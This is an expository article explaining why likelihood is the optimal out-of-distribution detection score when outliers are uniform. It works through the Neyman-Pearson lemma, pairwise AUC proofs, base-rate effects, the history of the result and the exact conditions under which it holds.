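# Why likelihood is the optimal out-of-distribution score when outliers are uniform, and what that result guarantees

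## What a detector's score is and what the result claims

Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs that do not come from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, and its confidence can be high even when the input belongs to none of them. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags out-of-distribution inputs so that a person can check them or the system can withhold an answer. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) already treated novel inputs as an important source of error in industrial neural networks, and tested a measure of novelty on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

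In current tumor diagnosis, hospitals use classifiers that identify a tumor's type from the pattern of chemical marks on its DNA (its methylation), which differs from one type to another. Such a classifier can only name types in its reference collection. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, gathered 33 clinical samples of tumor types missing from the training data. A neural-network classifier gave 14 of them a confidence above 0.9, the clinical threshold, so confidence did not reliably flag unfamiliar types. The team picked samples on which a deployed classifier had already failed, so 14 in 33 is not an estimate of how often this happens in a clinic. They also computed a score for how badly each sample's representation inside a network lines up with the known tumor types. The score's ability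 to separate the 33 samples from familiar tumors averaged 0.976, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

### Scores, thresholds and the two error rates

An inlier is an input drawn from the data distribution P, and an outlier is one drawn from some other distribution Q. These definitions depend on where an input came from, not how odd it looks, though the literature uses the terms loosely. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) gives the example of a distribution of cats. A dog comes from a different distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an improbable draw from the cat distribution. Some authors reserve "outlier" for the LaPerm and call the dog an "anomaly". Here, the dog is an outlier and the LaPerm is an inlier, even if a detector flags it.

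A score s gives each input x a number s(x), and a higher number means more outlier-like. The detector flags x when s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Two rates describe how well this works:

- the false-positive rate, P(s(X) > t), is the share of inliers that the detector flags;
- the true-positive rate, Q(s(X) > t), is the share of outliers that it flags.

The second kind of error is a missed outlier, and its rate is one minus the true-positive rate. Lowering t catches more outliers but also raises more false alarms. Suppose four inliers score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four outliers score 3, 4, 6 and 7. With t = 5, the detector flags no inliers and half the outliers. With t = 3, it flags a quarter of the inliers and three quarters of the outliers. With t = 2, it flags half the inliers and all the outliers.

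The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as t moves through all its values. (The letters stand for "receiver operating characteristic", a name left over from wartime radar.) A score that carries no information gives the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a perfect one gives a curve through the top left corner. The area under the curve, AUC or AUROC, condenses it into one number. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn outlier scores above a randomly drawn inlier, with ties counting one half:

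AUC = Pr(s(outlier) > s(inlier)) + ½ Pr(s(outlier) = s(inlier)).

The small example has 16 pairs of one outlier and one inlier. The outlier scores higher in 13 and ties in one, so the AUC is 13.5/16, or about 0.84.

These quantities depend only on the order of the scores, so taking a logarithm or changing the scale makes no difference. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that two scores have the same AUC for every possible pair of distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other.

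A score's ROC curve depends on the distributions P and Q. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, compared two detectors, ODIN and SNGP, built on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. When the outliers were other everyday photographs, from Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had the higher AUC, 0.991 against 0.974. When they were photographs of house numbers, from the SVHN dataset, SNGP had the higher AUC, 0.991 against 0.899. With its threshold set to flag 5% of the inliers, ODIN missed about 4% of the Tiny ImageNet outliers and 51% of the house numbers.

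### Which class is positive

Here the outliers are the positive class and a high score indicates an outlier, as in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* by Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026). Conventions differ between papers, so readers need to check them before comparing figures. The benchmark paper *OpenOOD* (2022) treats inliers as positive, and Bitterwolf and colleagues use scores that are high for inliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both choices of positive class in the literature, and some papers that don't state which they use.

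The AUC is the same whether outliers or inliers are the positive class, provided the score's direction is reversed along with the class. The false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, usually written FPR@95 and often reported alongside the AUC, can change with that choice. For example, if a detector scores 90 of 100 outliers above all 100 inliers and the other ten below all the inliers, its AUC is 0.9. If outliers are positive, the detector has to lower its threshold past all the inliers to catch 95 outliers, so FPR@95 is 100%. If inliers are positive, accepting 95 of them also lets in the ten low-scoring outliers, so FPR@95 is 10%.

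### Density, and why a low one sounds unusual

The score is computed from p, the density of P. The density p(x) is the share of inliers that fall inside a small box around x, divided by the volume of the box, in the limit as the box shrinks to x. The detection literature calls p(x) the likelihood of x, and a likelihood score is any strictly decreasing function of it. The usual choice is −log p(x), which is large where p is small.

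A density is probability per unit of volume, not a probability itself, so it can exceed 1 and its value depends on the unit of measurement. If a length is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and half a meter, its density on that range is 2 per meter, or 0.02 per centimeter. A thousand independent lengths of this kind, measured in meters, have a joint density of 2 to the power 1000, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. To get a probability from a density, one multiplies it by volume, or integrates it where it varies.

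Low density is an intuitive sign that something is wrong with an input. Ruff and colleagues define anomalies as the points where the density of normal data is at or below some cutoff. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik (2022) give the usual reasoning, which is that a small p(x) indicates that little training data lies around x, so a model has no good basis for an answer there.

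How much data a region holds depends on its volume as well as its density. A standard normal distribution in 1000 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet almost every sample lies in a thin shell about 32 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of around e^500. A small ball around the origin has so little volume that almost no samples land in it, despite its high density.

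The other problem is that inputs from a different distribution can fall where inliers are common. In Zhang and Wischik's example, the inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the outliers follow one with the same mean and a much smaller standard deviation ε. The outliers are concentrated near the peak of the inlier density p, so a likelihood score usually ranks them as more typical than the inliers. For ε = 0.1, its AUC is (2/π) arctan(0.1), or about 0.06, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhang and Wischik think the same effect explains the well-known cases in which image models gave higher likelihoods to photographs from a different distribution than to inliers.

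So whether low density is a good sign of an outlier depends on where the outliers are.

### The result

Let P and Q have densities p and q with respect to the same measure of volume. Then:

If q is a nonzero constant on a region that contains the inliers, every strictly decreasing function of p attains the highest possible true-positive rate at every false-positive rate, and therefore the highest possible AUC.

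"Highest possible" means highest among all scores that can be computed from the input x. Where p is flat, many inputs have the same score, and the detector can reach some false-positive rates only by flagging a random portion of those inputs.

For example, suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the outliers are spread evenly over that interval. Three quarters of the inliers are spread evenly over the first quarter of the interval, so their density there is 3. The remaining inliers are spread evenly over the rest, where the density is 1/3. A detector that scores by likelihood flags the sparse part first. Flagging all of it gives a false-positive rate of 25% and catches 75% of the outliers. A detector with the same false-positive rate that flagged only inputs in the dense part would catch about 8% of the outliers, because a quarter of the inliers occupies only a twelfth of the interval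 there.

The likelihood score's AUC in this case is 0.75, which is not very good, even though no score does better on this pair of distributions. If the inliers were also uniform over the same interval, the best AUC would be 0.5. The result also doesn't specify a threshold. A user can set the false-positive rate from inliers alone, for instance by choosing the t that 5% of them exceed, but the share of outliers caught at that t depends on Q.

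In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) state this result for the whole ROC curve. They credit Bishop with the earlier version, in which a cutoff on the density is the best single decision rule when outliers are uniform. The proof starts from the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), which gives the best ROC curve for any P and Q. When the outliers are uniform, q is constant, so the ratio depends only on p.

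The sentence rests on four assumptions.

1. The detector uses the true p. Ruff and colleagues point out that people know the law behind normal data in only a few settings, such as certain laws of physics; everywhere else an estimate takes its place, and errors in the estimate can change the ranking.

2. There is one fixed Q. A score that is best against one kind of outlier can lose against another, and Järve and colleagues cite a theorem by Fang and others that no method can learn from inliers alone to detect every kind of outlier perfectly.

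3. Q is uniform. This is what removes q from the ranking, and Ruff and colleagues describe it as a default for when nothing is known about the outliers, one that several standard methods adopt without stating it.

4. Someone has chosen a measure of volume. Both "uniform" and "density" refer to it, and Järve and colleagues show that merely stretching and squeezing an axis can turn the denser of two points into the sparser one.

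## Why ranking by the likelihood ratio gives the best ROC curve

The guarantee for likelihood scores is a special case of a theorem about any two known distributions. *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933) studies statistical tests, which use data to decide between two hypotheses. For a detector, the hypotheses are that x came from P and that x came from Q.

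Suppose a user will accept false alarms on 5% of inliers. Per unit of volume, flagging a small region around x adds p(x) to the false alarm rate and q(x) to the fraction of outliers caught. The likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is therefore the gain in outliers caught per unit of false alarm rate, so the user catches the most outliers by flagging the regions with the highest ratio until the false alarm rate reaches 5%.

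### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Let C(x) be the probability that a detector flags x. For an ordinary threshold rule, C(x) is either 0 or 1, and a value in between means the detector decides at random. The false-positive rate is the integral of C(x)p(x) over all inputs, and the true-positive rate is the integral of C(x)q(x).

For a given false-positive rate α, let C* be a rule that flags x when q(x) > k·p(x) and does not flag it when q(x) < k·p(x). We choose k, and how C* treats inputs where the two sides are equal, so that its false-positive rate is exactly α. By the lemma, no rule with a false-positive rate of α or less has a higher true-positive rate than C*.

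To prove it, take any competing rule C and look at the product

[C*(x) − C(x)] · [q(x) − k·p(x)].

This is never negative. Where q(x) > k·p(x), C*(x) is 1, so neither factor is negative. Where q(x) < k·p(x), C*(x) is 0, so neither factor is positive. Where the two sides are equal, the product is zero. Integrating over all inputs gives

TPR(C*) − TPR(C) ≥ k · [FPR(C*) − FPR(C)].

The right-hand side is at least zero, because k is not negative and C has a false-positive rate of at most α. So C* catches at least as many outliers as C. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives the same argument in terms of regions, where replacing inputs that only C* flags with inputs that only C flags means accepting lower likelihood ratios.

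We still need to find k. As k rises, the share of inliers whose ratio exceeds k falls. If it falls smoothly, some k gives exactly α. If many inliers have the same ratio, the share can jump from above α to below it, and the detector then has to flag only part of the tied group. The usual solution is to flag each tied input with a fixed probability, but any part of the group that contains the right share of inliers works equally well. Because q equals k·p throughout the group, every such part contains the same share of outliers. The textbook version of the lemma that *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) reproduces likewise leaves open which inputs to flag when the ratio equals k.

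The ordering doesn't depend on α, so the likelihood ratio, or any strictly increasing function of it, is the best score at every false-positive rate. Its ROC curve lies on or above every other score's curve, so it also has the largest AUC. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the likelihood ratio also has the lowest false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. Inputs where p is zero and q is not can only be outliers. They have an infinite ratio and rank first, since flagging them adds no false positives.

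### An example with four cells

Suppose every input falls into one of four cells of equal volume. (If the volumes differed, the cell with the fewest inliers might not have the lowest inlier density.) The table gives the share of all inliers that fall in each cell, and the same shares for two possible outlier distributions.

| Cell | Inliers | Uniform outliers | Ratio | Concentrated outliers | Ratio |
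|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5.00 | 0.10 | 2.00 |

When outliers are uniform, the ratio ranks the cells 4, 3, 2, 1, which is also their order from least to most dense. Flagging them in that order gives an ROC curve that runs from (0, 0) through (0.05, 0.25), (0.20, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.75) to (1, 1). The area under the curve is 0.6875, the highest any score can achieve. At a 10% false alarm rate, the best rule flags all of cell 4 and a third of the inputs in cell 3, which catches a third of the outliers.

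On the concentrated outliers, the likelihood score has an AUC of 0.425, worse than guessing. It flags cell 1 last, even though that cell holds 70% of the outliers and only half of the inliers. The likelihood ratio flags the cells in the order 4, 1, 3, 2 and gives an AUC of 0.64.

The curve's shape shows the mistake. Each cell contributes a straight segment that is p wide and q high, so its slope is the likelihood ratio. *Identifying Phase Space Boundaries with Voronoi Tessellations* (2016), a particle physics paper, uses this to explain the lemma by showing that the best curve takes the steepest segments first. Its slope therefore never rises from left to right, so the curve is concave. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) proves this in general. The likelihood score's curve against the concentrated outliers has slopes of 2, 0.67, 0.33 and 1.4. The last segment is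 steeper than the two before it, so ranking cell 1 earlier would improve the curve.

### The ranking does not depend on how common outliers are

The base rate π is the share of outliers among all the inputs that a detector receives. It seems as if this should matter, since an odd input is more likely to be an outlier where outliers are common. Writing r(x) for the likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule gives

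Pr(outlier | x) = π·q(x) / [π·q(x) + (1 − π)·p(x)] = r(x) / [r(x) + (1 − π)/π].

For a given base rate strictly between 0 and 1, (1 − π)/π is a positive constant, so this probability rises with r(x). Changing the base rate changes the probabilities but not their order. With the concentrated outliers, for example, cells 4 and 1 have ratios of 2 and 1.4. Their probabilities are 67% and 58% if half of all inputs are outliers, and 0.20% and 0.14% if one input in 1,000 is.

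The probability of being an outlier is therefore an optimal score. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) makes the same point about medical tests, where ranking patients by their probability of disease gives the highest sensitivity at every specificity.

When a classifier is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss to separate samples of inliers from samples of outliers, its optimal output is the probability above for the training mixture. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this output ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does, whatever the mixture. So a developer can train on equal numbers of inliers and outliers and still use the ranking where outliers are rare, as long as the outliers come from the same Q. The probabilities themselves would be far too high there.

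### A second proof, by pairs

The lemma implies that the likelihood ratio maximizes AUC. A direct proof that compares pairs of inputs also shows how much AUC another score loses.

Draw one inlier and one outlier and lay them side by side without labels, as x and y. If x is the inlier, the density of this outcome is p(x)q(y). If y is the inlier, it is p(y)q(x). The best guess is the arrangement with the larger density, so one should call y the outlier when

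p(x)q(y) > p(y)q(x),

which, where p is positive, means that q(y)/p(y) > q(x)/p(x). AUC is the chance of getting such pairs right, so a score that makes the best guess on every pair has the highest possible AUC. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, describes this as reducing a ranking problem to the classification of pairs.

The best guesses for separate pairs don't always fit into a single ranking. They could favor x over y, y over z and z over x. Here they cannot conflict, because each guess compares the likelihood ratios of two inputs, and an input's ratio is the same in every pair. Ranking by the likelihood ratio therefore makes the best guess on every pair.

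A score that puts a pair in the wrong order gets the smaller of the two densities instead of the larger, so it loses the difference between them. Adding up these losses gives

best AUC − AUC(s) = ½ ∬ |p(x)q(y) − p(y)q(x)| dx dy,

where the integral runs over the pairs that s orders wrongly. The factor of one half is there because the integral counts each pair twice, as (x, y) and as (y, x). If s gives two inputs the same score although their ratios differ, the pair adds half as much as it would if s had reversed it.

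*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* (Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis) derives an equivalent formula using the probability that a point is an outlier. That formula includes the base rate, which cancels when the formula is converted to AUC.

In the four-cell example with concentrated outliers, the likelihood score orders two pairs wrongly. It puts cell 2 above cell 1, which lowers the AUC by |0.50 × 0.10 − 0.30 × 0.70| = 0.16, and cell 3 above cell 1, which lowers it by |0.50 × 0.10 − 0.15 × 0.70| = 0.055. The total is 0.215, the gap between the likelihood ratio's AUC of 0.64 and the likelihood score's AUC of 0.425.

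The formula shows that reversing two inputs has almost no effect if their ratios are nearly equal or if the inputs rarely occur. A score attains the maximum only if it ranks practically every pair with different ratios in the same order as the likelihood ratio does.

The same calculation gives the maximum itself, which is ½ plus a quarter of the integral over all pairs.

### Thresholds and false alarms

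A user can set the threshold by weighting each kind of error instead of capping the false-positive rate. Paplhám and colleagues show that minimizing the weighted sum of the false-positive rate and the rate of missed outliers also gives a threshold on the likelihood ratio, equal to the weight on false positives divided by the weight on missed outliers.

Here the base rate returns, because the weights have to reflect how often each error can happen. If a false alarm costs a and a missed outlier costs b, the cheapest policy is to flag x when

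q(x)/p(x) > a(1 − π) / (bπ).

Suppose one input in 1,000 is an outlier and missing it is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold on the likelihood ratio is then about 10. In the four-cell example with uniform outliers, the highest ratio is 5, so flagging nothing minimizes the expected loss, even though the score has the best possible ROC curve.

A detector with a high true-positive rate can also be wrong about most of the inputs it flags. The share of flagged inputs that are outliers, called precision, depends heavily on the base rate of outliers. For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of outliers and flags 5% of inliers. If one input in 1,000 is an outlier, then 100,000 inputs contain 100 outliers and 99,900 inliers. The detector flags 90 outliers and 4,995 inliers, so under 2% of its flags are right. For half of them to be right at the same detection rate, it would have to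 flag only about 0.09% of inliers, or roughly one in 1,100.

At any given false-positive rate and base rate, the likelihood ratio gives the highest precision, since it catches the most outliers for the same number of false alarms. But that precision can still be too low to be useful. With the detector above, a person who has to check every flag would make more than 50 checks for each outlier found.

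### Telling distributions apart is not the same as finding errors

The likelihood ratio is the best score for deciding which distribution an input came from. Many users instead want a warning when a model's answer is likely to be wrong, and the ratio contains no information about the model's answers. A classifier may work well on photographs from a new camera but fail on a blurred image from its own training distribution.

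Paplhám and colleagues compared out-of-distribution detection with three other tasks used to evaluate measures of a model's uncertainty. In selective prediction, the model withholds some answers, and the best score is the expected loss of its prediction. In the regret task, the best score is only the avoidable part of that loss, which is how much worse the model does than the best possible predictor. In active learning, which selects inputs for people to label next, the best score for a single new label is how much that label would improve the retrained model.

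They first worked out these scores in an artificial regression problem with one input variable, where every distribution is known. The outliers are uniform there, so the best detection score ranks inputs with lower p higher. They took the top 20% of inputs under each score, from a set spread evenly over the range. The top inputs for detection lay where training data were scarce, while those for selective prediction lay in a region where the data were plentiful but noisy. Of the inputs in either top 20%, at most 1% were in both.

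The team then tested 14 methods of estimating uncertainty on real images. Measuring avoidable loss requires knowing how ambiguous each image is, so they used datasets in which several people had labeled each image. One was CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Eight others covered subjects such as plankton and microscopy, and the last, APPA-REAL, contains guesses of people's ages from their faces. On each dataset, the team ranked the methods by their performance on each task and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

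On CIFAR-10H, the rankings for detection and for regret had a correlation of 0.18 when the outliers were similar to the inliers and 0.04 when they were very different. The median across the datasets in the group of eight with stable regret rankings was 0.21. Agreement was better on APPA-REAL, at 0.64 and 0.47. Chance variation in training doesn't explain the low correlations on CIFAR-10H, because the regret rankings from two separate training runs had a correlation of 0.93. But the comparison covers only fourteen methods, so the CIFAR-10H results rule out close agreement but not moderate agreement.

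Some methods ranked very differently on detection and regret. A deep ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks, ranked first at detecting similar outliers, with an AUC of 0.902, but eighth on regret. SWAG, which averages over many snapshots of one network, ranked eleventh at detecting similar outliers and second on regret.

DDU is the most relevant entry here because it scores inputs by the negative log density of their features inside a network, which is a likelihood score on those features. It came first at detecting very different outliers and second at detecting similar ones, but fifth on regret and thirteenth in active learning. The regret ranking uses the log loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence. When the loss counted only wrong classes, DDU came first on regret too, so how well a score finds the inputs a model gets wrong depends on how the loss defines an error.

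A classifier's uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an input is an outlier. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that most detectors built on classifiers measure something other than whether an input came from a different distribution. Some measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose. But a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input, as the tumor classifier was, and unsure about a photograph that contains two familiar objects. The paper tests such scores on 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With thresholds that flagged 5% of the inliers, the scores missed over 60% of the outliers on average.

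Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data. These can fail because a classifier learns only the features that help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the outliers. Separating the three training classes did not require telling cats from dogs, and a standard distance score reached an AUC of only 0.537.

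To see how much of the problem lay in the features, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both inliers and outliers, which an ordinary detector cannot do. On a difficult set of outliers, its AUC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score, even with the largest network they tried. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little strong because a nonlinear classifier might extract more from the same features. Still, no score computed from the features can recover information they have lost.

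More training data doesn't necessarily improve detection. Some methods score an input by the uncertainty in the model's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though the outliers differ from the training data as much as before. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse with more training data.

They also criticize likelihood scores, writing that one can in general learn nothing about the likelihood ratio from p(x), because the ratio also depends on q. In their example, inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outliers one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The likelihood ratio rises steadily with x, so the best detector flags the largest values and has an AUC of about 0.92. The true inlier density falls off on both sides of 0, so a likelihood score also flags large negative values, where outliers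 are even rarer than inliers, and this lowers its AUC to about 0.86.

A worse model of the inliers would do better. If someone wrongly placed the inliers' mean far to the left, low density under that model would again mean large x, and the ranking would approach the best one. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with real data when they modeled ImageNet features as a mixture of normal distributions. As they replaced the fitted covariances with cruder ones, the model described the inliers less well but detected outliers better.

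These cases don't contradict the result about uniform outliers, because the outliers in them are not uniform.

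## How uniform outliers reduce the likelihood ratio to the likelihood

No score beats the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), but a developer who has only inliers can't compute it because q is unknown. If the outliers are uniform, q is constant, so p alone determines the ranking.

### Completing the proof

Let B be a region of volume V that contains the inliers, meaning that an inlier lands in B with probability 1. If the outliers are uniform on B, their density is 1/V inside B and zero outside it. At every x in B,

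q(x)/p(x) = 1 / (V·p(x)).

Since V is constant, the ratio depends only on p and increases as p decreases. Where p is zero, the ratio is infinite and the likelihood score is also at its highest. Any strictly decreasing function of p therefore ranks inputs in B in the same order as the likelihood ratio. How it ranks inputs outside B affects neither error rate, because no inliers or outliers occur there. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, any such score has the highest possible true-positive rate at every false-positive rate, and so the highest possible AUC.

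The ranking doesn't involve V, so nobody has to know how large B is or where it ends. Turning the score into a probability does require V, along with the base rate π:

Pr(outlier | x) = π / [π + (1 − π)·V·p(x)].

Suppose the inliers follow a standard normal distribution and one input in 100 is an outlier. If the outliers are uniform between −5 and 5, an input of 3 has a 19% chance of being an outlier. If they are uniform between −50 and 50, the chance is only 2%, because far fewer of them land near 3. In both cases, an input of 3 is more likely to be an outlier than an input of 2 and less likely than an input of 4.

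### Earlier versions of the result

Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* treated outliers as uniform about three decades ago. For a given outlier base rate π, the rule with the fewest errors on average flags x when π/V exceeds (1 − π)p(x), or equivalently when p(x) is below π/((1 − π)V). As π goes from 0 to 1, this cutoff takes every positive value, so repeating Bishop's argument for each base rate produces every threshold of the likelihood score. The Neyman-Pearson lemma then shows that each threshold gives the highest detection rate possible at its false-positive rate.

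Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, came to the same place from a definition. They called an input anomalous if the density of normal data there, measured against a known reference distribution, is at most some level ρ. Now mix inliers with random draws from the reference distribution, in the proportion 1 to ρ. If h(x) is the density of the inliers relative to the reference, the probability that an input x from this mixture is an inlier is

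h(x) / [h(x) + ρ],

which is above one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. Finding the low-density inputs is therefore the same task as telling inliers from reference draws. When the reference distribution is uniform, those draws are uniform outliers.

This explained why a popular method worked. Practitioners had been scattering artificial points among their data and training an ordinary classifier to separate the two, without a theory of where to put the points or how many to use. It also let them measure the classification error using only held-out inliers and the known reference distribution. They couldn't directly check how well an estimated region matches the true high-density region, because the true one is unknown, but Steinwart and colleagues proved that the estimated region converges to the true one exactly when the classification error converges to its minimum. They also noticed that statisticians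 had been maximizing an equivalent quantity, the "excess mass", since the 1980s.

The version for statistical tests followed in 2006, when Hero stated in *Geometric entropy minimization (GEM) for anomaly detection and localization* that a threshold on the density gives the most powerful test at a given false-positive rate against uniform outliers, even when the outliers are mixed with inliers. Scott and Blanchard (2009) put the argument in the form used here in *Novelty detection*. The likelihood ratio gives the optimal test at each false-positive rate, and when outliers have constant density, that test is a threshold on 1/p. They thought the uniform assumption was very unlikely to hold in practice.

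Optimality for AUC follows from the 2009 statement, since the highest curve has the most area under it. *Anomaly Ranking as Supervised Bipartite Ranking* (Clémençon and Robbiano, 2014) also proved the AUC version by showing that ranking by density and separating the data from uniform noise are the same problem, with the same optimal scores and the same area to optimize.

So when Järve and colleagues write in 2025 that they sharpen and extend Bishop's result, they are right about Bishop, but others had already taken that step. Their paper does bring the result to a literature in which likelihood had a poor reputation, as a motive for experiments on learned features. It also turns the question around and asks which outlier distributions make likelihood optimal. The ratio then has to be a function g of the inlier density alone, so that

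q(x) = p(x) · g(p(x)).

A constant q solves this equation, with g(p) proportional to 1/p. They present it as one solution and don't look for the others.

### The exact condition on the outliers

The full answer is that the likelihood score has the best ROC curve if and only if q/p is a non-increasing function of p. (Exceptions don't matter if they are confined to a set of inputs that has probability zero under both P and Q.)

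This follows from the pair formula for AUC. For the likelihood score to reach the maximum AUC, almost every pair of inputs with different likelihood ratios must have its larger ratio where p is smaller. Inputs with the same p must then have the same ratio, so the ratio is a non-increasing function of p. Conversely, if the ratio is a non-increasing function of p, no pair lowers the AUC. A score with the maximum AUC also has the best ROC curve, because no curve rises above the best one and falling below it anywhere would reduce the area.

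The ratio may stay constant while p changes. The likelihood score then ranks inputs whose ratios are equal, which doesn't make detection worse. In the extreme case where Q equals P, the ratio is 1 everywhere and every score is optimal, with an AUC of 0.5.

The equation from Järve and colleagues implies that q is constant on each level set of p. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because g must also not increase with p. Zhang and Wischik's narrow normal outliers satisfy the level-set condition, but g increases with p there. The likelihood score therefore ranks inputs in exactly the wrong order, and its AUC of 0.06 is the lowest any score could get for these distributions.

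Widening the outliers instead of narrowing them reverses this. Let the inliers be normal in any number of dimensions, and let the outliers be normal with the same center and shape but k times the spread in every direction. Dividing one density by the other gives

q(x)/p(x) = C · p(x)^−(1 − 1/k²),

where C is a constant. For k > 1 the exponent is negative, the ratio falls as p rises, and likelihood is optimal although the outliers are nowhere near uniform. As k grows, the exponent approaches −1, its value for uniform outliers. In one dimension the AUC is (2/π) arctan(k), or 0.70 when the outliers have twice the spread and 0.94 when they have ten times the spread.

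The shape has to match as well as the center. If the inliers are standard normal in two dimensions and the outliers differ only in having twice the spread along the first axis, the likelihood ratio depends only on the first coordinate, whereas p depends on the distance from the center. The best score has an AUC of 0.705, compared with 0.684 for the likelihood. The loss is small, but the result for uniform outliers does not apply to this case.

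Contamination is a different way to depart from uniformity. Suppose a collection of supposed outliers is really a mixture, with a fraction ε of uniform outliers and the rest inliers. Its density is (1 − ε)p + ε/V, and the ratio becomes

(1 − ε) + ε / (V·p(x)),

which still falls as p rises. A cutoff on p is therefore the best rule whatever ε is, which statisticians express by calling the test uniformly most powerful. Hero gives its true-positive rate as a weighted average: (1 − ε) times the false-positive rate, plus ε times the rate against purely uniform outliers.

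In one of Hero's examples, the inliers are normal in two dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outliers are uniform on a square with sides of length 1. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the best rule catches 86% of the outliers. If only a tenth of the test points are outliers and the rest are inliers, the same rule flags about 18% of all the points. A detector that uses the distances between neighboring training points, and doesn't explicitly estimate the density, came close to the best rule's performance.

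The same algebra works for any kind of outlier. Scott and Blanchard show that mixing inliers into Q changes the likelihood ratio only by an increasing transformation, and they use this to learn detectors from unlabeled data. Stray inliers in a benchmark's outlier set therefore pull every score's AUC toward 0.5 but don't change which score is best.

Uniform outliers in the training data also leave the ranking unchanged, if one can recover the density of the mixture exactly. That density is a constant plus a multiple of p, so it ranks inputs in the same order as p. Scott and Kolaczyk, in *Annotated Minimum Volume Sets for Nonparametric Anomaly Discovery*, relied on this to search for odd traffic on Abilene, a network that linked American universities. They had about 1,000 ten-minute measurements of traffic on two links into Atlanta, and no clean training sample. An earlier method with access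 to every link in the network had identified 11 anomalies. Three of them were among the six measurements that the density ranking put first. With only 11 known anomalies, this is a modest test, and it can't show whether the anomalies were uniform.

### The region has to contain the inliers

The proof assumes that every inlier lies in B. If some inliers fall outside B, the likelihood ratio is zero at those points because no outliers land there, so an optimal detector flags them last. The likelihood score tends to flag them early, because inputs outside B are often where the data is sparse.

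The damage is easy to bound. Let δ be the share of inliers outside B, and draw one inlier and one outlier at random. If the inlier is in B, the likelihood score orders the pair just as the likelihood ratio does. If the inlier is outside, the ratio always orders the pair correctly and the likelihood score may not. Hence

best AUC − AUC(likelihood) = δ · Pr(likelihood orders the pair wrongly, given an inlier outside B) ≤ δ,

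with a tie counting as half an error.

This bound makes the result usable for normal inliers. The theorem never strictly applies to them, because a normal distribution puts some probability outside every bounded region and no distribution is uniform over an unbounded one. But only about six in ten million standard normal values fall outside the interval from −5 to 5, so if the outliers are uniform on that interval, the likelihood score's AUC is within 0.0000006 of the best possible.

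The condition always holds for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They all lie in the unit cube, so a uniform distribution on the cube covers every possible inlier. Samples from this distribution look like television static.

The likelihood score can fail when the region is too small, even if the outliers are uniform on it. Suppose the inliers are standard normal in 10 dimensions and the outliers are uniform on the box where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. The likelihood score ranks inputs by their squared distance from the origin, which averages 10 for inliers, one for each coordinate. For outliers it averages only 3.3, because the square of a uniform value between −1 and 1 averages one third. The outliers are therefore near the origin, where p is high, and most inliers are further out.

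The likelihood score's AUC is about 0.037. No outlier in this box can have a squared distance above 10, but 44% of the inliers do, so the detector has to flag 44% of the inliers before it catches its first outlier. A crude rule that flags everything inside the box catches all the outliers at a false-positive rate of 2.2%, for an AUC of 0.989. Since 97.8% of the inliers are outside the box, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.978, and the actual shortfall is more than 0.95.

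Dimension makes this worse. In one dimension, with outliers uniform between −1 and 1, the same calculation gives an AUC of 0.37.

### Minimum-volume sets

The result also follows from comparing volumes, without a likelihood ratio. Let G be the set of inputs in B that a detector accepts as normal. The detector's false-positive rate is the share of inliers outside G, and the share of uniform outliers it misses is the volume of G divided by V. So for a false-positive rate of 5%, the best detector accepts the smallest-volume set that holds 95% of the inliers.

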